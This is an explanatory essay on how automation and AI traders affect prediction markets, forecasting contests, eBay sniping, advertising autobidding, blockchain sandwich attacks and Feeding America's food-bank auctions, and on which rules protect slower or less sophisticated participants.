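Anyone can qualify for Polymarket's exemption by posting a limit order, whereas Crypto.com's depended on who the trader was, so a customer who bought faster software would still have had to wait three seconds. The delay could also protect Crypto.com's own profits. Bloomberg Law's *Crypto.com Hiring Sports Market Maker to Trade Against Customers* (2025) reported that the company was recruiting a trader for a team that would trade against its customers, and that team would be exempt from the delay if it counted as a market maker.

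### Programs that lose to other traders

The rules can also hurt fast programs. Polymarket reports a trade as soon as its computers match two orders, but the trade becomes final only when the blockchain records it. Shen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found in *The Ghosts of Polymarket* that some traders exploited this delay to avoid settling trades that were about to lose.

Between August 2025 and August 2026, about two million matched trades failed to settle. Shen and colleagues attribute almost half of these failures to deliberate action and estimate that the traders responsible avoided $103.7 million in net losses. This figure does not measure the traders' profit, which the researchers could not trace reliably.

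Some of these traders exploited arbitrage bots. Suppose a bot buys Yes for 45 cents and then No for 50, to lock in a profit of five cents. If the Yes trade fails after the bot has bought No, the bot is left holding only No, which is an ordinary bet. A person who waited for the Yes trade to settle before buying No would have avoided this, but might have missed the opportunity.

Polymarket has introduced some protections, but Shen and colleagues found that the problem continued. Banning the traders' accounts has limited effect because they create large numbers of disposable wallets.

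## Forecasting contests and language models that trade

In a forecasting contest, everybody answers the same questions, and their probabilities are scored once the outcomes are known. Nobody trades, so one contestant's answer doesn't use up an opportunity for another. Two people who both give an event a 95% chance earn the same score. In a market, the first of them to buy contracts at 62 cents may leave none at that price for the second.

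### How a score rewards honesty

The score has to give contestants a reason to report what they believe. The Brier score does this by penalising the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes there is a 70% chance of rain expects the smallest penalty from forecasting 70%.

| Forecast reported | Penalty if it rains | Penalty if it stays dry | Average penalty expected |
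|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

The honest forecast has the lowest expected penalty. If the forecaster believes *p* and reports *r*, the expected penalty is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*r* − *p*)². The forecaster can't change the first term, and the second is zero only when the report matches the belief. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule. A rule that penalised the absolute difference between forecast and outcome would not be proper, because someone who believed 70% would expect a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 70% and only 0.30 for reporting 100%.

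A proper scoring rule is strategy-proof for anyone who wants the best average score, but a prize for first place can reward dishonest forecasts. Suppose a contestant is just behind the leader with one question left, and both think the event has a 70% chance of happening. If both report 70%, the leader wins. If the contestant reports 10% instead, they win whenever the event doesn't happen, which they expect 30% of the time. A developer who may enter several bots can also have each one gamble differently. Such gambles are less likely to succeed in contests with more questions.

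### Speed and attention in a contest

Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs a seasonal contest, the Metaculus Cup, for both people and programs. The autumn contest lasts four months, with new questions every week and $5,000 in prizes (Metaculus, 2026).

Metaculus averages a contestant's score over the time a question is open, so a late update still lowers the score, but only for the length of the delay. Suppose a question is open for 30 days and decisive news arrives on the tenth. If a program updates its forecast within a minute and a person does so a day later, the person's outdated forecast counts for one extra day of the 30. A trader who was a day late would probably have missed the whole profit.

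Attention matters more, because someone who first answers halfway through earns points for only half the time. An article that Guild of Scientific Troubadours (2025) reposted describes this reward for "coverage" as an unfair advantage for machines.

Programs can also answer far more questions than people can. In early 2026, 173 bots competed on 297 questions in a separate Metaculus tournament for software. At half an hour each, these questions would have taken a person almost 150 hours. Metaculus ranked the bots by total score, so a bot could rise by answering more questions or by answering them better. One bot had an average score good enough for the top five but came 41st because it answered only 51 questions.

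Metaculus sensibly used total scores, because a bot can get a high average by being lucky on a few questions. An organiser can remove the advantage of answering more questions without rewarding luck by having everyone answer the same ones, with enough questions for luck to even out but few enough for people to finish.

### Programs against professional forecasters

Programs have risen quickly in the Cup. The best program came 25th in June 2025 and eighth that September. In the spring 2026 contest, people took the first two places and a program from the start-up Preseen came third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. AI systems took the top two places in the contest that ended in September 2026, as the news agency AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026).

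The Cup is a weak test of whether programs have better judgement. It has only about 50 or 60 questions, most contestants are amateurs, and it rewards coverage, which favours software. The standings also change a lot. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) includes a leaderboard from 20 August with a bot in first place and people in second and third. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, argued a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best people, but now thinks they are close.

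The bot tournament includes a better comparison, in which ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions in spring 2026. Metaculus hid their forecasts so that the bots could not copy them. On yes-or-no questions, it compared the professionals' median forecast with that of ten leading bots. It chose these bots by their results on questions the professionals had not answered, which avoided picking bots that had merely been lucky on the shared ones. Scores depended on forecasts at one set moment, so constant updating earned no extra points.

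*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's average score per question against the professionals in each season. A negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

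These scores use logarithms of the probabilities. On a yes-or-no question where the professionals gave 50% to what happened, a score of −20 means the bots gave it about 41%, and a score of −0.26 means they gave it 49.9%.

The summer gap is far too small to show that either team was better. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 94% of the time. The professionals did better as individuals. Four of the ten beat every bot, down from nine in the spring.

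When Wilson combined all 274 summer entrants into one team, the team scored −12.08, much worse than the ten best, because the weaker bots made the combined forecast less accurate. Software is easy to copy, but adding more bots does not necessarily improve a combined forecast.

ForecastBench is a continuing test that compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Good Judgment replied in *Not So Fast* that an AI which bases its forecasts on market prices will change them whenever the market moves, even when the market overreacts. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but its objection is fair. A program can score well by copying a good price without adding any judgement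 of its own, so it matters that Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts.

### Language models trading real money

Good forecasts do not guarantee trading profits. Some Polymarket bettors often picked winners but paid too much for them to profit. *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six language models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi from 12 January to 9 March 2026. Every 15 to 45 minutes, each model received the latest prices, could search the web, and decided whether to trade. All six lost between 16.0% and 30.8% of their starting money.

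From 9 February the same models also traded real money on Polymarket, where they lost an average of 1.1%. Zhang and colleagues compare this with an average loss of 22.6% on Kalshi over the same weeks, but that figure is hard to reconcile with the account balances. The Kalshi accounts were down by an average of 13.8% on 14 February and 24% on 9 March. The 22.6% could be right only if they had lost almost nothing by 9 February and then lost more than a tenth of their value in the next five days.

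The models lost less on Polymarket than on Kalshi, but the two trials differed too much to show that they forecast better there. They made 481 trades on Polymarket in four weeks, compared with 2,916 on Kalshi in eight, and one model avoided any loss on Polymarket by not trading. They could also search all of Polymarket, whereas on Kalshi they had to choose from 29 series of contracts. Weather bets made up between 71% and 97% of the Kalshi positions that each model held until the result, so the Kalshi trial mostly tested weather forecasting.

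In this set-up, the models also lacked most of the structural advantages that trading programs usually have. They could not post limit orders, so they always had to accept prices posted by others. The prices they saw were from the start of each cycle and could be out of date by the time they traded. They also closed more than half of their positions before the result. Zhang and colleagues note that the gap between buying and selling prices is often two to five cents. A trader who buys at 50 cents and sells at 48 loses 4%, and doing this five times with the whole account would lose about 18%, even if every forecast was reasonable.

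Poor forecasts also contributed. Models whose first purchase in a market was more often right tended to finish with more money, but those that did more research did no better.

Zhang and colleagues also tested four newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but only for three days and with simulated money. On Polymarket their results ranged from a 10.06% loss to a 6.02% gain. Three days is too short to separate skill from luck, and simulated orders go through even when nobody would have taken the other side. Astral Codex Ten repeats start-up founders' accounts of large profits from AI trading on Kalshi, but founders have more reason to talk about successes than failures. None of this evidence measures how well the models of late 2026 trade, and the early losses are a poor guide because forecasting programs improved so much during the year. A better model would still pay the spread,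 though, if it could only take existing offers.

In May, the trading app Robinhood announced that customers could connect their own AI agents to their accounts (Galanis, 2026, *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*). An agent that checks prices every half hour is still slow by the standards of an exchange, so its owner would still lose any race to trade first.

### Whether AI traders can combine what they know

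A market price is most useful when it combines facts that different people hold. Galanis tested whether language models can combine information this way in a market with three traders. Each trader received private information about whether a contract would pay, and the three traders' combined information was always enough to determine the answer.

The traders took turns trading with an automated market maker that set its prices with a proper scoring rule. Under this rule, a trader maximises expected profit from the current turn by moving the price to the probability they believe. If the price is 50% and the first trader believes 80%, moving it there earns about £19 on average if that belief is right. A second trader with the same belief then has nothing to gain. A market with a proper scoring rule can therefore still reward whoever goes first, unless the experimenter fixes the order, as happened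 here.

In the easiest version, each trader knew the answer to one of three yes-or-no questions, and the contract paid if at least two answers were Yes. In the hardest, each trader knew the answers to the other two traders' questions but not their own, and the contract paid only if exactly two were Yes.

Suppose all three answers, A, B and C, are Yes, so the hardest contract is worth nothing. The first trader sees that B and C are Yes but doesn't know A, so the contract has a 50% chance and the price stays at 50%. The second trader is equally unsure about B and also leaves the price alone. The third trader can now work out C as follows:

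- If B and C had both been No, the first trader would have known that the contract was worthless and pushed the price to zero. That didn't happen, so at least one of them is Yes.
- If C had been No, the second trader would have used this to infer that B was Yes. Since the second trader could also see A, they would have known the result and moved the price to 0% or 100%.
- The second trader didn't move the price, so C must be Yes and the contract is worthless.

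Galanis ran 1,772 markets in the first wave, in January 2026. In the two easiest versions, the typical market ended with a probability of almost 100% on the correct answer. That probability fell to 73% in the third version and 50% in the hardest, which is no better than guessing. People reach a similar limit in related experiments, where most manage no more than two steps of reasoning about what others know.

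In April, Galanis ran 576 more markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These stronger models combined information more often in the three easier versions but not in the hardest. Their mistakes there were less harmful, because more markets ended near 50% and fewer ended with a high probability on the wrong answer. In the main experiment, accuracy did not improve when markets were longer or when traders could post public messages.

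Speed gave no agent an advantage in this experiment, but agents that scored higher on an index of general ability still earned more. An agent's profits fell as the average score of its group rose.

### What people can still add

Rules that remove the reward for speed do not protect people from better forecasters. Suppose a contract has a 75% chance of paying $1, a program estimates this correctly, and a person thinks the chance is 60%. In a batch auction that clears at 65 cents, the person sells and the program buys. The person loses ten cents on average, even though neither trader acted first. In a forecasting contest, the person would lose points for the same mistake, and perhaps a prize or some influence, but would have no money at stake.

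By November 2026, Alexander (2026) judged in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that specialised AI forecasters equalled or beat the best people on standard questions, and that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude were only about six months behind. AI forecasts are also much easier to get, since hiring a team of superforecasters can cost thousands of dollars and take weeks.

Human teams can still do better than a market price. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compares superforecasters' forecasts with Polymarket's prices for 16 races on the day before the election. With Alaska still undecided, the superforecasters had the better Brier score either way, 0.086 against 0.101 if the Democrat won there and 0.108 against 0.130 if the Republican did. But the superforecasters were more confident about Democrats in several states that Democrats then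 won. Errors in such races tend to go the same way, so the result is closer to one good forecast than to 16 independent ones.

Private knowledge is a more dependable human contribution. A nurse may know that a hospital ward is about to close before anything about it appears online for a program to find. A contest gives the nurse less reason to share this than a market does, because a correct forecast earns a few points on one question, whereas a trader who is sure can stake more.

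People can also choose the questions. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, put forecasts from experts, the Metaculus community and three AI companies side by side in *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026). AI forecasters can supply a probability for each event, but somebody first has to decide which events would count as damage to democracy.

Some useful questions are also hard to score. Alexander lists conditional forecasts among the open problems, such as how a Democratic victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Only one election result occurs, so nobody can observe what would have happened under the other. A good record on ordinary questions is only indirect evidence that a conditional forecast is sound, and whoever relies on the forecast has to judge whether its reasoning makes sense.

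## Automated auctions for goods, advertisements and blockchain transactions

Programs that help people bid in online auctions usually do so by acting at a better moment or watching for longer. Bidders seldom have to forecast anything, since someone who wants a used camera knows better than any program what it is worth to them. How much a program helps can depend on a single auction rule. For some years, eBay and Amazon auctions differed mainly in how they ended, which let economists measure the effect of that rule.

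### Last-second bidding on eBay

eBay auctions usually last several days, so eBay offers proxy bidding to spare people from watching them. A bidder enters the most they would pay, and eBay's software raises their bid by the smallest permitted step whenever somebody bids against them. If one person enters $100 and another $70, the first leads at slightly more than $70. This is almost a second-price auction, where bidders can do no better than bid what the item is worth to them, so eBay advised people to enter their true maximum early and let the software bid for them.

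The advice would be sound if everybody followed it, but many people enter a low bid and raise it only when somebody outbids them. Ockenfels and Roth (2002), in *The Timing of Bids in Internet Auctions*, give the example of an antique coin that is worth $100 to one bidder and $110 to a rival who bids this way. Suppose the rival has bid $60. If the first bidder enters $100 three days before the end, the rival has time to go higher and wins the coin. If the first bidder does so five seconds before the end, the rival has no time to respond, and the first bidder gets the coin for about $61.

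eBay users call this sniping too, although the victim is a slow bidder and not a trader with an out-of-date price. Dealers have a further reason to do it. An early bid from a known expert tells everyone else that an antique is genuine, and a bid in the last few seconds tells them too late.

Amazon's auctions also used proxy bidding, but a late bid extended the auction until ten minutes had passed without another, so an attentive rival always had time to respond. In *Last-Minute Bidding and the Rules for Ending Second-Price Auctions*, Roth and Ockenfels compared 240 auctions on each site that ended between October 1999 and January 2000. They timed each Amazon bid against the deadline in force when it arrived.

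| | eBay | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Computer auctions with a bid in the last five minutes | 40% | about 3% |
| Antiques auctions with a bid in the last five minutes | 59% | about 3% |
| All auctions with a bid in the last minute | 89 of 240 | 1 of 240 |
| All auctions with a bid in the last ten seconds | 29 of 240 | 0 of 240 |

More experienced bidders bid later on eBay and, less clearly, earlier on Amazon, which suggests that people learned when to bid under each site's ending rule. But buyers and sellers had chosen their site, so the two groups might have differed in other ways. *An experimental analysis of ending rules in Internet auctions* (Ariely, Ockenfels and Roth, 2005) avoided this problem by assigning people to a rule at random. At first, about 40% of bidders bid late under every rule. By the eighteenth auction, about 10% did so when late bids extended the auction and 80% when the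 ending was fixed. With a fixed ending and a one-in-five chance that a late bid would fail, the figure was 50%.

Late bids sometimes fail, and software can reduce that risk. Late bidders in Roth and Ockenfels's survey typically said that about 10% of their planned bids arrived after the close, and that something kept them away from the computer in another 10% of cases. The sniping service eSnipe, which automatically places a customer's bid in the last seconds, reported that only 4.5% of its bids failed in September 2000. It could do better than these bidders without judging what the goods were worth. Ockenfels and Roth observed that such programs "would hardly help on Amazon", and that the firms selling them aimed mostly at eBay.

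Sniping, or bidding in the last seconds of an auction, gives bidders a real advantage, but it seems to be worth little money. Ely and Hossain (2006), in *Sniping and Squatting in Auction Markets*, bid in 566 eBay auctions for new DVDs. They placed some bids on the first day and used a paid service to place the others five seconds before the end. Sniping won 52.6% of auctions and early bidding won 47.6%. After adjusting for differences between the auctions, sniping gained 18 cents per auction, or slightly more than 1% of the value they had assigned to a DVD. Early bids provoked bidders who raise their offers in steps, but they also drove other buyers to quieter auctions for the same film, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. Sniping may gain more on a rare item, because rivals can't switch to an identical auction.

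The effect on losing bidders may matter more to eBay than the 18 cents. Backus, Blake and colleagues (2015), in *Is Sniping A Problem For Online Auction Markets?*, studied newcomers who were leading five minutes before the end of their first auction and then lost. About half never bid again. Those who lost in the last three seconds were less likely to return, by 3.5 percentage points in a simple comparison and by about 18 in one designed to isolate the effect of sniping. The second comparison used the time of day, because sniping's share of bids peaks in the middle of the night, when people are asleep but programs are still running.

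As an alternative to extending the auction, Ockenfels and Roth suggested that eBay accept last-minute bids in advance and count them all together at the close. Like a batch auction, this would make the speed of a bid irrelevant, and bidders would not have to be online at the end. They also recognised that eBay might not want this, because if everyone used the option, bidders would learn nothing from one another's bids and sellers might get lower prices.

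### How a web page sells an advertisement

People can snipe by hand on eBay, though less reliably than a program, but they cannot bid by hand in the auctions that fill advertising space on web pages. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes the steps. When someone opens a page, its publisher offers the space to a selling service and identifies the visitor, often by a cookie stored in their browser. The selling service may add what it knows about the visitor and pass the offer to an exchange. The exchange invites bids from buying services that act for advertisers, and the visitor sees the winner's advertisement. A large platform that sells space on its own pages can carry out all of these steps itself.

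Buying services typically have about a tenth of a second to respond while the page loads, which is too short for a person. Bidding by hand would not be worthwhile even with more time. If showing an advertisement once is worth half a cent, a minute of a person's time at $15 an hour costs fifty times as much.

Advertisers used to get around this by setting a standing bid for each group of search terms. *Revenue Guarantees in Autobidding Platforms* (2026) explains that this became impractical as the number of auctions grew, so platforms began to bid on advertisers' behalf. The advertiser now states a goal, and an autobidder turns it into a bid for each ad space. *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising*, a survey by Google researchers (Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and colleagues, 2024), lists the common goals: the most clicks within a daily budget, the most sales at a given average cost, or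 the most sales value for a given return on spending. According to *Optimal Type-Dependent Liquid Welfare Guarantees for Autobidding Agents with Budgets* (2025), the vast majority of advertisers have adopted autobidding.

### How an autobidder chooses its bids

Suppose a shoe shop wants at least $2 of sales for every $1 it spends, and four ad spaces are for sale in second-price auctions. The shop's autobidder predicts the sales from each space, multiplies each prediction by the same number and bids the result.

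| Space | Predicted sales | Highest rival bid | Bid with a multiplier of 0.5 | Bid with a multiplier of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10 | $2 | $5.00 | $8.00 |
| B | $6 | $2 | $3.00 | $4.80 |
| C | $12 | $8 | $6.00 | $9.60 |
| D | $5 | $5 | $2.50 | $4.00 |

With a multiplier of 0.5, the shop wins A and B and gets $16 of sales for $4. With 0.8, it also wins C and gets a total of $28 of sales for $12, or $2.33 per dollar. Space C misses the target by itself, but A and B were cheap enough to make up for it. To win D as well, the shop would need a multiplier above 1, and its return would fall to $1.94 per dollar, below the target.

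The autobidder bids *mv* for a space with predicted value *v*. It chooses the largest multiplier *m* for which the total value of the spaces it wins is at least the target *τ* times their total price. The best multiplier is never below 1/*τ*, here 0.5, because a space that meets the target by itself is always worth buying. Aggarwal and colleagues show that when the auction is strategy-proof for ordinary buyers, an autobidder with the right multiplier does as well as if it had known every price in advance and picked the best set of spaces.

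But finding the right multiplier requires forecasting the other bids. A person who wants one painting in a second-price auction can ignore rivals' bids, but the shoe shop's autobidder has a target for its average return, so it should buy C only if A and B turn out to be cheap. In practice, the autobidder estimates the multiplier from past auctions and adjusts it, bidding more when its return is above the target and less when it is below.

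Bidding became harder when Google's ad exchange moved to first-price auctions in 2019. Winners pay what they bid, so a single multiplier is no longer the best strategy, and the autobidder must calculate how far below the value to bid in each auction. The advertiser's task may still be simple. *Revenue Guarantees in Autobidding Platforms* cites a 2019 test on real data, for one type of autobidding system, in which advertisers had very little to gain by misstating their budgets or what a sale was worth to them.

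### What autobidding does to the market

When every advertiser uses an autobidder, the spaces may not go to the advertisers who value them most. For example, two shops might each want at least $1 of value per dollar spent. Space X is worth $100 to the first shop, and nobody else wants it. Space Y is worth $1 to the first shop and $100 to the second. The first shop gets X for nothing, so its autobidder can spend $100 on Y and still meet the target. It multiplies the shop's $1 value for Y by 101, bids $101, beats the second shop's bid of $100 and pays $100. The two spaces produce $101 of value, but they would have produced $200 if the second shop had won Y.

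A person bidding for profit would not do this, but the autobidder is following its instructions, which were to get as much value as possible while meeting an average. *Tight Inapproximability for Welfare-Maximizing Autobidding Equilibria* (2026) notes that the loss can't get much worse than in this example, because the total value is at least half of the maximum once no autobidder can do better by changing its multiplier. The paper's own result is that finding an outcome with a better guarantee is computationally hard.

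The bids may also never settle. Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues (2026) proved in *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions* that autobidders following a simple adjustment rule can behave chaotically, so that a tiny difference in the starting bids grows until nobody can predict the later ones. This can happen with only two autobidders and two items if the autobidders adjust in large enough steps. They cite earlier work showing that, under closely related rules, advertisers still get at least half of the possible value even if the bids never settle. The proofs use specially constructed markets and don't show how often real advertising markets come close to this behaviour.

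Advertisers have a more immediate reason for concern, because the company selling the space often supplies the autobidder too. If the shoe shop spends half of its sales revenue on buying the shoes, the $16 in sales from spaces A and B leaves $8 after paying for the shoes and $4 after also paying for the advertisements. When the autobidder adds C, it still meets its target and sales rise to $28, but the shop's profit halves to $2 while the platform collects $12 instead of $4.

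The shop could avoid this by setting a higher target or, where the platform offers it, by asking for profit instead of sales. But the example shows why a platform has little reason to discourage loose targets. Aggarwal and colleagues note that when every autobidder spends up to its limit, the platform earns the most that the advertisers' budgets and targets allow. The autobidders use the money that a buyer would otherwise save in a second-price auction to buy more advertisements.

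A platform can also design the autobidder to improve its own results. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* describes platforms as pursuing both the advertiser's goal and their own revenue. *Large-Scale Auto-bidding with Nash Equilibrium Constraints* (2025) proposes a system that maximises platform-wide totals, such as the value of all goods sold, on the condition that no advertiser could do better by changing its own bids alone. This condition protects advertisers, but several sets of bids may satisfy it, and the platform would choose the one that suits it best.

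Anagnostides and colleagues mention as an advantage that advertisers can easily check whether an autobidder has delivered the promised return. The shoe shop can see that it got $2.33 per dollar, but this figure doesn't show that it could have got $4 per dollar by buying less. An autobidder from an independent company would have less of a conflict of interest, but might have less data about the platform's visitors.

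For small advertisers, autobidding removes a large disadvantage, since a bakery can now bid as quickly and in as many auctions as an airline. There is little direct evidence on whether the bakery gets equally good results. *Model Monotonicity in Autobidding Auctions* (2026), a theoretical study, warns that more accurate predictions can interact with budgets in ways that affect market concentration and access to advertising space. A bakery with a few online orders a week also gives the software little data about its customers, so predictions for the bakery may improve less than those for the airline.

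### Buying a place in the queue on a blockchain

Ethereum processes transactions in batches called blocks, about one every 12 seconds. Whoever assembles a block decides the order in which its transactions take effect. The order matters when two programs are competing for the same bargain, so they bid for the earlier place by offering a higher fee.

Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues (2019), in *Flash Boys 2.0*, recorded these contests by connecting their own computers to the network. In one case from November 2018, somebody had apparently misplaced a decimal point and offered to buy an obscure token at ten times its market price. A program could buy the token elsewhere on the same exchange, sell it to this person and keep about $267. Two programs bid against each other for the trade, making 42 and 43 bids in about 13 seconds, although the auction was over after five. The winner paid a fee of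 about $5, and the loser paid about $1.50 because Ethereum also charges for failed attempts.

Daian and colleagues found more than $6 million of such riskless revenue, counting only the simplest kind of trade on a few exchanges. The winning program typically kept 65% of the revenue after fees, and most opportunities attracted only one program. A few programs dominated for months at a time. The researchers had run their own program in 2017 and estimated that it could earn about $2,500 a day, but after they published the idea, others soon outcompeted it.

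Some of the revenue came from people's typing errors. On a public page about one leading program, several users begged its owner to return their money, including one who described being a single parent in a job they hated. Nobody can verify these stories, but the errors are visible in the records.

Whoever controls the order of transactions can profit from it. Daian and colleagues called this profit "miner extractable value" because miners then assembled Ethereum's blocks, but it is now usually called maximal extractable value, or MEV. They warned that MEV could endanger the blockchain itself, because a large enough profit might tempt miners to rewrite past blocks to capture it.

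### Trading around a user's order

A program can also profit from an order that contains no mistake. Many blockchain exchanges have a reserve of two tokens instead of an order book and set the price by formula, so each purchase makes the next one more expensive. Before they enter a block, orders usually wait in a public pool where any program can read them. In a sandwich attack, a program sees a large purchase coming, buys just before it and sells just after.

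*The Marginal Effects of Ethereum Network MEV Transaction Re-Ordering* (2025) gives an example from 10 May 2025. A user was about to spend 0.83 ether, Ethereum's currency, on a token called RATO and would have received 167.1 million units. A program bought RATO first and pushed up the price, so the user received only 157.4 million, about 6% less. The program needed no information about RATO except that this purchase was pending, and it then sold its RATO for $128 more than it had paid.

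The user's one direct defence is to limit how much worse than the displayed price the trade may be. On a $1,000 trade with a 1% limit, a sandwich attack can take about $10 at most. But if the limit is too tight, ordinary price movements will make the trade fail. Ethereum averaged more than 4,400 sandwich attacks a day between October 2022 and September 2024.

Another defence is to keep the order out of the public pool. On Ethereum, users can send orders privately to the companies that assemble blocks. Some private routes include an auction in which programs bid for the right to trade just after the user, and part of the winning bid goes back to the user. Other blockchains have no public pool at all, and Tron has one but is supposed to process orders by time of arrival. Heimbach, Solmaz and colleagues (2026), in *No Place to Hide*, looked for sandwiches around orders with these kinds of protection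 from July 2023 to June 2026. They counted only programs that had carried out at least 100 sandwiches.

| Blockchain | Sandwiches | Programs | Profit before fees | Share of profit spent on fees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solana | 28.0 million | 8,631 | $383.4 million | 10% |
| Tron | 38,567 | 12 | $901,000 | 29% |
| Ethereum (private routes) | 30,607 | 7 | $622,000 | 59% |
| Base | 1,889 | 4 | $3,000 | 20% |
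| Arbitrum | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| Monad (from November 2025) | 0 | 0 | – | – |

The protections failed in different ways. Tron's rule had the same weakness as a continuous order book, because a program that saw an order in the public pool could race it to the computer assembling the block. On Ethereum, the auctions for the place behind a user's order sometimes revealed enough about the order for a program to get in front of it as well. On Solana, the early evidence pointed to some of the operators who assemble blocks and receive orders before everyone else. Since 2025 it has pointed more to particular trading apps, whose users would have no practical way to discover this.

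Private routes on Ethereum seem to help. Heimbach and colleagues found an average of 96 sandwiches a day on private orders, even in the busier of two long periods of activity, compared with thousands a day in the earlier count. But the two counts use different methods and mostly different dates, and neither shows how many orders went by each route, so a user can't work out from them how much safer the private route is.

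The amounts earned are also uncertain. *Sandwiched and Silent* (2025) found 2,932 sandwich attacks on private orders on Ethereum in November and December 2024, earning about $100 each, while the average in *No Place to Hide* is about $20 before fees. These studies each found that only a handful of operators carry out the attacks. *How to Serve Your Sandwich?* (2026) found no sign of sustained or economically meaningful sandwiching on the networks built on top of Ethereum, which mostly use private pools. The tiny profits on Base and the absence of attacks on Arbitrum fit this finding.

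Some exchanges fill orders in batches. CoW Protocol, for example, collects users' orders and has programs called solvers compete to fill each batch, with one price for each token. No order in the batch comes before another, so a program can't profit by placing its own trades before and after one of them. But if a solver has to buy some of the tokens on an ordinary exchange, another program can still sandwich that purchase. None of these studies measures how much batching saves users.

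### What the person still decides

A bidder on eBay chooses both the item and the most they will pay for it. If they enter a maximum of $100, a rival's sniping program can win the item but can't make them pay more than $100. An advertiser sets only a goal, and an autobidder chooses what to buy and how much to bid. If the goal is badly chosen, the advertiser can lose money across thousands of purchases while reports show that the autobidder is on target. A blockchain user chooses a price limit and a route for their trade but doesn't take part in the auction for places in the queue. In that auction, programs the user never sees are bidding for the chance to trade just before or after them.

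These choices suit people because each takes only a few minutes and then applies to every later bid or trade. Better default settings could therefore help people who never learn how the auctions work. For instance, a wallet that sends orders by a private route by default protects even its least experienced users.

eBay has tried to keep the person in place by contract. Since 20 February 2026, its user agreement has named "buy-for-me agents" and bots based on language models among the automated tools that need its permission, along with any system that places orders "without human review", as Value Added Resource's *eBay Explicitly Bans AI "Buy For Me" Agents* shows by printing the old and new wording side by side. The older version already prohibited automated access without permission, so the change is smaller than it sounds. CX Network's *eBay puts third-party AI agents on watchlist* reports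 that eBay wants to preserve the buying experience for people. But the eBay bidders who suffer most from automation lose to programs whose owners have already chosen the item and the maximum price, so a requirement for human review would do little for them. Extending the auction after a late bid would help them more, and eBay would not have to find out who was using software.

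## Food banks and school places: rules that spare people from strategy

In July 2005, Feeding America, a US charity that distributes donated food, began to auction that food to its member food banks, and Boston's school committee voted to change how the city assigned school places. Both had to deal with participants who differed widely in staff, time or skill at strategy. Neither had AI in mind, so the evidence is about sophisticated and unsophisticated people and organisations, but it matters here because a program with time and computing power to spare will usually be one of the sophisticated participants.

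### How Feeding America auctions food

Feeding America gives about 300 million pounds of food a year to some 210 regional food banks, which supply local pantries and soup kitchens. Until 2005 the food banks waited in a queue, and Feeding America offered the next truckload to whichever had received least relative to the poverty in its area. *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor* (Prendergast, 2017) describes the drawbacks. Feeding America didn't know what food banks already had from other donors, and it once offered potatoes to Idaho when the food bank there had a warehouse full of them. Each food bank also had four to six hours to answer, so only a few could consider a load before it spoiled or the donor lost patience.

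Prendergast, an economist, sat on the committee that designed the replacement. Food banks now bid for truckloads in an internal currency called shares, which they can't spend on anything else or exchange for dollars. Feeding America hands out shares in proportion to need, so a food bank with rich donors can't use their money to outbid one without them. Every night it redistributes the shares spent that day in the same proportions. If food banks spend 10,000 shares on Monday, one with 2% of the total need receives 200 that night. The number of shares grows only when the supply of food does, which keeps prices fairly steady.

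The committee worried that the details of a market would favour large food banks. In a continuous auction, a large food bank could assign an employee to watch and bid at the last moment, as snipers do on eBay, but one with only a few staff could not. Feeding America therefore takes sealed bids, closes the bidding at noon and 4 p.m. on weekdays, and lists every load at least two hours beforehand.

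It also offered small food banks several kinds of help, some of which they hardly needed.

| Help | Problem it addresses | How much food banks used it |
|---|---|---|
| Joint bids | A small food bank can't use a whole truckload | 1.2–2% of winning bids |
| Interest-free credit in shares | The most popular loads cost more than a small food bank has | About 11% of winning bids from 2008 to 2011 |
| A Feeding America employee who bids for them | Many directors had never bid online | Only while a director was on holiday |
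| A committee that hears appeals for more shares | The formula may miss some needs | Never |

The auctions are not strategy-proof, because winners pay what they bid. Prendergast argued for second-price auctions, but the others thought it more important that everyone could understand the price. Prices are steady, so food banks can look up what similar loads sold for, which makes it easier to guess how little they can bid and still win.

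### How the small food banks fared

The bids showed that food banks valued some foods much more than others, though every pound had counted the same in the queue. A pound of cereal sold for as many shares as 49 pounds of fresh produce. Food banks with plenty of other donors bought small amounts of expensive food or saved their shares, which lowered prices for the rest. Food banks that concentrated on cheaper food got 66% more of it than under the queue, and 10% more expensive food.

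Under the queue, a food bank with 10% more need received about 10% more pounds of food. After the change, it received only 4.3% more, according to Prendergast's 2016 draft of *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks*. The published version (Prendergast, 2022) reports that small food banks acquired 72% more pounds per client than large ones, with little loss of nutrition, and that the reallocation raised the value of the food by 21%.

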